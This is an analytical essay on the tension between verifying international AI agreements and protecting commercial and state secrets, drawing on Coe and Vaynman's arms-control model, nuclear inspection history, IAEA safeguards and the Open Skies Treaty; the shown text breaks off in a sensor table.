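# Verification Intrusiveness and the Protection of Commercial and State Secrets in AI Agreements

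## What verification reveals and why states resist it

Verification is the process of checking that a party keeps to an agreed rule. It may rely on observation from a distance, records that the parties exchange, or on-site inspections. In an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), the inspected party may be a state or a company, and the inspector may be another state, an international body or a regulator. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives verification three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting a compliant party prove its compliance. But an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance usually learns other things too, and a rival may value that information more than the inspected party values the agreement.

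Governments have hardly begun to deal with this problem for AI. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Researchers have gone further on paper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

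### One request to a data centre

Suppose a treaty of this kind caps any single training run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An inspector visits a data centre and asks for the log of its largest run in the past quarter. The log shows 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second for 50 days. That comes to about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the cap.

The treaty entitles the inspector to know only that the run was under the cap, which proves compliance. But the inspector has also learned the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the speed that the operator's engineers get out of each chip, which would be useful to a competing developer. A real log would probably also include customers' names and a history of breakdowns. Everything beyond whether the run complied is collateral information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1951 CIA report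 on disarmament that already weighed which superpower would gain more from the "collateral" information that inspections produced.

Intrusiveness describes how far a verification measure reaches into the inspected party's sites, records and systems. The least intrusive measures are national technical means, a state's own instruments, which need no cooperation from the other side. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering as examples. A satellite can spot a data centre's roof and cooling plant but cannot count the operations in a training run. On-site inspectors can read logs, open racks and question staff.

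Managed access is a compromise between the two. The inspected party may cover, remove or restrict sensitive items, but must still answer the inspector's question by other means. In the example, the operator could black out the customers' names and the speed per chip. A device that both sides have examined could then add up the operations and report only whether the total exceeds the cap.

AI developers and their governments have four kinds of secret to protect in such a visit.

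- Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
- Know-how covers the methods, settings and lessons behind a model, which a person can remember and carry away.
- Data means the material that a developer trains on, along with whatever customers send through the system.
- Infrastructure means the number, type, layout and location of the chips, their power supply and security, and any other work that shares the building.

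In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) writes that states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors will obtain the insights their advantage depends on. He notes that developers generally let outside evaluators query a model without showing them the training data, algorithms or weights. Governments have started to treat much of this information as a security matter. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration by ten governments to jointly protect sensitive technology, including software, knowledge and components, from theft and smuggling. A treaty inspector from outside that group would be asking for close access to the same kinds of technology.

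### A state that may arm and a state that watches

Arms control is usually thought to be rare because each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman reply that secrecy is a choice, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could open its territory until no doubt remained. They use a formal model to explain why states don't do this.

Two states, A and B, have a dispute. B may arm, and A monitors B. In each period, A either takes a costly action, which can represent war, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers B a share of what they dispute. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it may then secretly invest in arms. The investment succeeds with some probability, and everyone sees a success immediately. If it fails, A may or may not detect the attempt. For an AI treaty, "arming" could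 represent a forbidden training run and "costly action" an all-out race.

When state A monitors state B, an agreement between them must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B does not find it worth trying. The security requirement is that monitoring must not give A so large an advantage that A would rather exploit it than keep the agreement. The tension between these requirements is called the transparency-security trade-off.

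The simplest case is a "closed" deal, in which B admits nobody and A relies on national technical means. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the investment succeeds and becomes visible (λ) or because it fails and A notices (τ(1−λ)). The values in the table are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

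| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next period counts relative to one now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to find |
| k | Cost to B of one period of investment | 0.05 |
| W − V | What B expects from conflict once armed (W), less what it gets if A catches it and the deal ends (V) | 4 |
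| S | What both sides together save by having a deal | 0.5 |

The temptation comes to 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.33. The left-hand side is 0.475 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). The deal holds only if τ is at least 0.66, so A needs about a two-in-three chance of catching a hidden attempt in any period in which B makes one. If satellites and spies can provide that, the agreement doesn't need on-site inspections.

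The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If the race that the deal prevents were twice as expensive (S = 1), A would need a detection chance of only about 0.27. If the chance of quick success rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, the requirement would climb from 0.66 to about 0.83. The second result is worrying for AI because better algorithms could let a hidden project reach a forbidden capability faster and with less computation. For similar reasons, Harack and colleagues include rapid algorithmic progress in their planning as a pessimistic assumption.

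### When every level of access is too much

When A's own means fall short, B can open up and raise the chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman call this an "open" deal, and it must satisfy two conditions. The first is the inequality above, with the higher detection chance that access brings and with the value of punishment adjusted, since A may now punish B while knowing more about it. The second condition is new:

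1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

M is what A expects from conflict after inspecting B, and V is B's value once inspections have ended. The left-hand side adds up what each side could get by leaving the agreement, A by using what it learned to attack or race, and B by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The right-hand side is the total value the two can share, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of that total will keep both sides in the agreement.

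With the same illustrative numbers, a deal saves 0.5 in total, and B expects to gain about 0.35 by refusing access and arming for one period. Under the second condition, access can therefore add at most about 0.15 to what A expects from conflict before the deal breaks down.

Whether that is enough depends on how quickly secrets leak as monitoring improves. Suppose A detects 30 percent of attempts without access, its military gain rises linearly as access raises detection from 30 to 100 percent, and B loses whatever A gains.

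| Gain to A from complete access | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.61 | none |

No inspection regime works in the last row, because any visit thorough enough to reassure A reveals more than B can tolerate. The leak also raises the level of detection that A needs, because it worsens B's fallback and A must keep more for itself, which leaves less to reward B for complying.

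Conversely, Coe and Vaynman prove that where access reveals nothing of military use, some level of imperfect monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting cheating may be. In their account, the collateral information that monitoring reveals blocks agreement. A device or procedure that detects cheating equally well but leaks less would therefore make a deal easier to reach. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for example, describes a design intended to do this, which discloses only information the parties have agreed on in advance and keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility.

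In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that, without a deal, a state stays closed to inspectors even when everyone knows it is arming, because secrecy still protects its position in a conflict. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have no violation to hide, which is how they interpret Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war. The appendix also extends the model to two states that both arm and monitor each other. In that case, a severe trade-off between transparency and security on either side is enough to prevent any deal, so an AI treaty would need terms that limit the security risk to both Washington and Beijing.

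The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the treaty limits. Small, quick activities that resemble civilian work need closer inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, a slow process done in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could happen quickly at any of many military bases. The severity also depends on what else is in the building and who runs it. Inspecting a civilian plant in a country with a free press reveals little new, while inspecting a military site in a closed state may reveal a great deal.

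AI falls between these cases. Large data centres are conspicuous, and Harack and colleagues think that states can broadly track each other's investment in computing and power without cooperation. They find unilateral methods of limited use, however, for learning what the chips are computing. States would have to rely mostly on cooperative checks for that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of those checks need substantial access to data centres, and recommends building AI facilities apart from sensitive military installations and from data centres that do other work. That would put fewer unrelated secrets within an inspector's reach, but it would not protect the developer's own.

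### Battleships, bombers and the bare cupboard

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races. The interwar race shows the difference between the closed deal and the failed open one most clearly, because the same powers negotiated over several kinds of weapons in the same years.

The Washington and London Naval Treaties limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They contained no provision for inspection and did not need one, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. In 1932 the British Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. Espionage could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice a large one.

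Aircraft and armies were harder to verify. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians. Spies could not tell from outside where civil aviation ended and military aviation began. The powers knew that inspection could have settled the question, because the Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and both Britain and France thought that this had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

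Britain refused. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States had similar worries, including that Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The powers reached no agreement on land or air forces.

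Because these papers are internal, they are good evidence of what British officials feared, but they fit the two-player model less neatly than Coe and Vaynman's summary suggests. Much of the British anxiety concerned France, a friendly power that Britain had guaranteed against German attack under the Treaty of Locarno. Inspections would have shown the French that this guarantee was nearly worthless. The model has no allies, so it leaves out this kind of damage. A government considering an AI agreement may likewise worry as much about what its partners and investors learn from an inspection as about what its rival learns.

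Coe and Vaynman also checked a competing explanation, that states tried to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. They found that negotiators discussed the distinction but never agreed on it, and each country described the arms it relied on most as defensive. Verification does not explain why Germany and Japan later abandoned the naval treaties, though. They did so after political change at home, when the ships were as easy to count as before.

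The other two cases are Iraq after the Gulf War and the Cold War rivalry, in which the superpowers mostly agreed to limits they could monitor unilaterally and admitted inspectors only when they judged the risk to be mild. Coe and Vaynman calculate from a standard dataset that the three arms races together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This does not show that the trade-off caused 40 percent of all arming, and Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off probably explains a substantial portion of the failures to control arms.

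### Companies, leaders and leaks that last

The players in Coe and Vaynman's model are states, and disclosure harms them only through war or an arms race. Most frontier AI secrets belong to companies, whose losses the model's inequalities leave out. A developer whose training methods reach a competitor loses money and position even if the balance of power between states does not change, so an inspection could be safe in Coe and Vaynman's sense and still ruin the firm that hosts it. Firms can also act on that fear before any treaty exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. A government weighing an AI treaty would hear from its own companies too.

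The model also leaves out leaders who gain from secrecy itself. B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict with A. A ruler may have other reasons, such as hiding corruption, waste or a failing programme from the public or from rivals at home. Coe and Vaynman touch on this when they report that the Soviet leadership came to see its generals' resistance to inspection as a cover for bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Such a leader might refuse even an inspection that gave the other side no military advantage, and better inspection technology would not change that decision.

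The model also assumes that A never receives a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that their results would still hold with a modest rate of false alarms, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Computer systems produce errors constantly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay, warns that an AI agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It proposes that the parties agree beforehand on steps of escalating disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. Each step would expose more information to resolve doubts, so false alarms would increase how much an inspection regime reveals.

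The model's most serious omission for AI may be that some leaks are permanent. It assumes that B can end access and return to the position it held before inspections began. This is roughly true of some military information, because a state can move its missiles and change its guard rotas, so that what the inspectors saw goes out of date. But AI model weights remain usable by anyone who has copied them, and inspectors keep the know-how they have understood. If ending access does not undo a leak, B has to judge the access it grants by the worst use anyone could later make of it, and the range of acceptable inspections is narrower than the table above suggests.

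## How nuclear verification moved from satellites to inspectors on site

States have bargained over access to secret sites more in nuclear arms control than in any other field. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen agreements with verification requirements over about half a century. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly did their own checks of each other's missiles and tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium into bombs. In both settings, inspectors started with little access and later gained more.

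### Three inspections or seven

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Time's chronology of the talks, Washington suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and Moscow countered with three. Moscow withdrew that offer in November 1961, claiming that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies" into the country.

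In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, but that inspectors would need some way to confirm they had reached the right place and freedom to work within a limited area. He also noted that the United States had reduced its request from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, and the Soviet offer had not changed.

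The gap of four visits mattered less than it seemed to. That month William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained the technical case to CIA director John McCone, who recorded the conversation in a *Memorandum for the File* (Office of the Historian, 1963). Foster expected 40 or 50 Soviet seismic events a year that instruments could not identify, and thought other intelligence might explain up to half of them. McCone also noted that an American weapons laboratory expected to need six or eight tests to turn a new fusion device into a weapon of even limited effectiveness.

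For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose that 22 events in a year remain suspicious, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting one particular test | Chance of visiting at least one of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 64% |
| 7 | 32% | 93% |
| 10 | 45% | 99% |

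Real inspectors would do better than this by going to the most suspicious events first. Even so, three visits would probably expose a weapons programme, while ten would give less than an even chance of exposing a single test. Foster's staff similarly thought the Soviet Union could probably hide one small test or a few, but not a meaningful series.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should tolerate. Foster's position supports this, since he thought six inspections acceptable when official policy called for ten. Daley also describes how opponents of a ban used real technical doubts. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics assumed the easiest conditions for this and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban.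 Supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

### What the number left out

The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was. Khrushchev wanted to confine visits to earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that an unexplained tremor in a quiet region would be more suspicious than one in an active region. He accepted that the site might be beside a sensitive defence installation and believed that negotiators could find an arrangement for such cases, but he did not describe one. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* shows that in January 1963 Foster told the Soviet negotiators that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the visits. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, asked more bluntly, "the number of what?", according to the records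 of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva.

Negotiators also considered replacing some visits with machines. The Soviet Union offered three "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on its own territory, and the United States wanted ten. An international team would have analysed their tapes. Kennedy objected that the three proposed sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones. He argued that stations there would help to detect events but do little to identify them as earthquakes, and so would not reduce the number of suspicious cases. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations. The black box was an early need-to-know design because it recorded only ground motion, whereas an inspector could observe other things on the way to the site. However, its value depended on its location, which the host controlled.

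The inspecting side also had secrets to protect. Some stations in the American detection network were in countries that had not made the stations' presence and purpose public. Putting recordings from these stations into a shared system would have exposed them, so Washington considered building duplicates elsewhere. Foster's plan also relied heavily on intercepted communications, and McCone warned that the Soviet Union could end that source by laying land lines.

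The two governments held ten private meetings in January 1963 before the Soviet side broke them off. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The envoys settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Underground testing remained legal because monitoring a ban on it would have required inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the three governments accepted a closed deal because they could not agree on an open one.

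Khrushchev's reasons are uncertain. He had told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he offered it only to reach agreement. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, suspected that Khrushchev mainly wanted the treaty to isolate China. If Harriman was right, an inspection quota gave Khrushchev little he needed, and safeguards against spying would have made little difference.

### Satellites and a promise not to hide

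In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that building missile defences would cost both countries vast sums without making either much safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* credits this letter with starting the process that led to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The resulting 1972 agreements capped long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences, but did not provide for inspectors on either country's territory.

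Both agreements relied on national technical means, chiefly photographic satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately block their view. This promise provided a modest form of access. A state could not put false roofs over its silos during construction, but it did not have to admit inspectors or hand over documents.

The method of checking also shaped what the negotiators limited. Satellites could photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but the images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. This left open one of the most important parts of the arms race, as both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile.

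The arrangement worked fairly well for large fixed objects. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that was too large to hide, and later corrected the violation. States could make a comparable promise not to disguise the power lines and cooling plant of their AI data centres, which would make it easier for other states to find and measure the buildings.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

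On-site inspection of missiles began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Perkovich traces the treaty's terms to a 1981 proposal that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded President Reagan to make. The administration made the proposal partly to look willing to negotiate, so that Congress would fund new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev's government surprised Washington by agreeing six years later.

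A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation. But the Soviet Union assembled its main banned missile, the SS-20, at Votkinsk, the same plant where it assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two had similar first stages, so satellite images of a large canister leaving the plant could not show which missile was inside.

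The treaty therefore allowed American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and watch the gate. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray the contents of large containers. Soviet inspectors had matching rights outside a plant in Utah. Neither side's inspectors could check smaller shipments or enter the factory floor, where they could have studied machinery and working methods.

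Inspectors who counted every large canister at the gate would still learn how fast the Soviet Union was producing the SS-25, which the treaty did not restrict. The X-ray images were a harder problem because the canisters usually held missiles that the Soviet army meant to deploy. An image good enough to rule out an SS-20 would also reveal some of the SS-25's structure, while a deliberately poor one would leave the Americans in doubt. The useful approach was therefore to limit how much of the canister the scanner covered and how much detail it recorded. Negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty faced the same difficulty with aerial cameras and capped their resolution.

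### Counting warheads under covers

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, went further by covering the long-range weapons at the centre of each side's deterrent. Each government declared the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons. The other side checked those declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, and tracked missile test flights by radar. Baker notes that the inspections consisted mostly of simple measurements. Inspectors could compare a missile's length and diameter with the declared figures without knowing how it worked.

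New START, signed in 2010, had lighter verification than START I. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and dropped the permanent post at Votkinsk. But its warhead counts were more exact. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START counted the warheads actually on board. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it.

The shape of that front end was sensitive, so the inspected side could cover each warhead, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the hosts claimed that a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. This is a simple form of managed access, in which inspectors learn the number of warheads but not their shape. Inspectors did not have to confirm that an object was a real warhead, which is much harder, because the treaty counted any nuclear object on the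 missile as a warhead.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had completed the treaty's reductions in 2018 and, as Perkovich observes, made no further cuts in deployed weapons.

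Baker reports that the INF, START and New START verification systems had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations they are known to have faced. A successful deception, however, would not appear in the record. Detection also did not guarantee a remedy. Resident inspectors left the INF post at Votkinsk in 2001, when their treaty rights ran out, and Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States eventually found the violation by its own means and accused Russia publicly, but it failed to change Russian policy and left the treaty in 2019.

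### Strategic points in a nuclear plant

The IAEA's task differs because it mostly inspects civilian sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Under the treaty, as quoted in the IAEA's glossary (2022), safeguards serve "the exclusive purpose of verification" that the state is keeping its promise. This wording gives a state grounds to object if an inspector asks about anything else.

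The IAEA's model agreement, drawn up in 1971 and published in 1972, set out procedures for applying this principle. It limited routine inspections to the plant's records and to "strategic points", places chosen in advance from the plant's design where measurements, taken together, supply the information necessary and sufficient for safeguards. The IAEA had to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state could reject a proposed inspector, and could ask the IAEA to study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises.

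Inspectors can work under these limits because nuclear material can be counted and weighed like stock in a warehouse. They test whether the books balance:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should hold 1,050. If the inspectors measure 1,048, two kilograms are unaccounted for, and they compare that figure with the expected measurement error. The calculation needs only scales and samples at the entrance, the exit and the stores. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The inspectors learn how much the plant produces, but they need not learn how its machines are built. Brazil later tested the limits of this approach by covering its centrifuges at Resende.

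The procedure could show that a state had not diverted declared material, but it did little to find material the state had never declared. Iraq used this gap. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections of its declared facilities while pursuing a secret weapons programme, partly on the same site. The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

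The IAEA already had the formal right to request a "special inspection" if it found a state's information inadequate. But such a request amounted to a public accusation, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Baker likewise writes that visiting a suspect site is politically much easier under the newer agreements than under the older ones.

### Complementary access

The IAEA strengthened its system in two stages, first using powers it already had and then seeking new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt alongside its basic agreement. A state that adopts it must declare more, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, and anywhere on a declared nuclear site, under a power called complementary access.

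The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, but two hours are enough for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working. The short notice makes the power useful, because a state has little time to clear out a laboratory in two hours. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces to collect dust. Laboratories can then analyse single particles in the dust to work out how highly the uranium was enriched.

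That technique can reveal past nuclear work from a short visit. The head of the IAEA reported to its board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, after complementary access in 2019 and 2020. A host can remove equipment before inspectors arrive but has trouble removing every particle. A sample may therefore also reveal past work that inspectors could not see on site and that has nothing to do with the question that prompted the visit.

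The managed access clause limits this exposure. A state may restrict what inspectors see for three reasons: to keep them from learning how to make weapons material, to meet safety or physical security rules, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The state may shroud equipment, log off computers or have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. But the restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If the state cannot grant access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

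In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 "in-field verifications", which include inspections, checks of plant design and complementary access, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The visits covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the IAEA's annual statement. That is an average of about two visits per location, with equipment doing much of the monitoring between visits.

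Xinhua's total does not separate complementary access from other visits. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, the IAEA used complementary access 183 times in 3,011 verifications that year, about one visit in 16, up from 140 times in 2017. Overall activity has hardly changed since then, so inspectors probably still do not use their most intrusive power routinely, though only newer figures for complementary access could confirm this.

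The annual statement also shows that a state that gives the IAEA less access receives a weaker conclusion, or none, even if it has done nothing wrong. By the end of 2025, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 138 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 138, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material, including any undeclared material, remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating the other 63. For 32 states without a protocol, it could reach a conclusion only about the material they had declared. Another 11 still had an old form of agreement for states with little nuclear activity, and the IAEA could reach no conclusion about them.

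### Scoring intrusiveness

Comparing these regimes by eye is difficult, so Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to put a number on each of them. They scored 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University between 0 and 100, using six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
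- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
- what the agreement provides on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The team gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access a weight of 2.0 each, and automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life cycle 1.5 each. It gave less weight to independence and national technical means because it regarded them as background architecture.

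| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there are exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons, which are among the most dangerous, has no verification protocol, while Open Skies, which only allows observation flights, scores above the high-risk average.

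These figures deserve caution. They come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and the team chose the weights itself, though its online tool lets readers change them. A treaty also gains points for having many mechanisms, so several shallow checks can outscore one deep one. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, scores only 17.35, even though it gives observers complete freedom of access to every station on the continent at any time, a broader right than any inspector had under START I. Governments could grant that right easily because they kept few secrets there.

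Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. That fits the top three treaties but not the Iran deal in fourth place, under which Iran opened its facilities and the other countries lifted sanctions.

### Thaw, scandal and better concealment

Each large gain in access between the superpowers followed a political change. Khrushchev revived his inspection offer after the Cuban crisis, and Gorbachev accepted inspectors whom earlier Soviet leaders had kept out. Perkovich cautions that negotiating restraint can itself improve relations. An agreement may therefore contribute to the political change that seems to explain it.

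Baker concludes that the discovery of how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon drove governments to strengthen the IAEA's safeguards system considerably. Even so, the Additional Protocol took six years to arrive, and 44 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had not brought it into force at the end of 2025. Iraq had opened its sites after a military defeat, and Iran accepted deep access in exchange for sanctions relief, so pressure and incentives also contributed to the move toward on-site inspection.

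Better ways to hide secrets do not seem to have been enough by themselves to secure agreement. In 1963 Kennedy offered precautions against spying, and both sides had a design for unmanned stations, but the talks still failed. Later, protections such as the post outside the factory gate, the covers on the warheads and the managed access clause were introduced together with access. They probably made it easier for officials with secrets to guard to agree, but we cannot tell from the record how much difference they made, because no government accepted comparable access without them.

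Precedent also mattered. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends that governments start with a limited system for AI that they can expand quickly when they want to. He also thinks some secrecy objections are manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even shared those of their nuclear weapon bases.

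The comparison with AI is weaker for what lies inside the building. A missile inspector could measure a canister or count covered warheads without learning anything that would help build one, but an AI inspector who reads a training log may leave with usable know-how. China also has little part in the nuclear precedent. Perkovich notes that only the United States and Russia have negotiated limits on or reductions in their nuclear arsenals. China accepts IAEA safeguards at selected facilities under a voluntary agreement, but it has never let a rival's inspectors count its missiles.

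## Camera resolution limits in the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed in 1992, let members fly unarmed aircraft over any part of each other's territory but limited how much detail the aircraft's cameras could record. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, worked mostly under rules about where they could go.

### A proposal that waited 34 years

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their armed forces and photograph each other's territory from the air. He presented this as a way to reduce the fear of surprise attack. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) point out in *Open Skies* that the United States would have learned much more from the photographs, because it was an open society and the Soviet Union was a closed one. American nuclear planners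 also lacked accurate locations for Soviet targets. Eisenhower already knew that a new high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, would soon let him photograph the Soviet Union without permission.

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, gave other reasons for refusing. He told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked, and that the plan left out forces stationed abroad, where the United States had a growing network of bases. Soviet negotiators openly made the charge of spying in the 1980s, at talks in Stockholm on monitoring military exercises, where one of them called such inspections "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data". They also argued that a state using its own aircraft could hide extra equipment on board. The Soviet delegation accepted aerial inspection twenty days before the talks ended.

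President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in May 1989, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's promise of openness. American officials had to decide how much they were willing to reveal. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not pose an unacceptable risk to sensitive programmes.

### Any place, limited detail

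At first the Soviet Union wanted to close some areas to flights on national security grounds. It would accept only ordinary cameras and a coarse radar that could not separate objects less than 10 metres apart, while Western governments wanted a wider set of sensors. In October 1990 the two foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that Moscow would open its whole territory and, in return, a host could insist that observers fly in the host's aircraft. Dunay and colleagues call this right decisive in winning over the Soviet military, which feared hidden sensors. This case is better evidence than the nuclear cases that a protective measure can help produce an agreement. Politics still mattered, because other points stalled the talks until the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991.

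The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allows four kinds of sensor and sets a limit for each.

| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic cameras | 30 cm | Detailed pictures in daylight |
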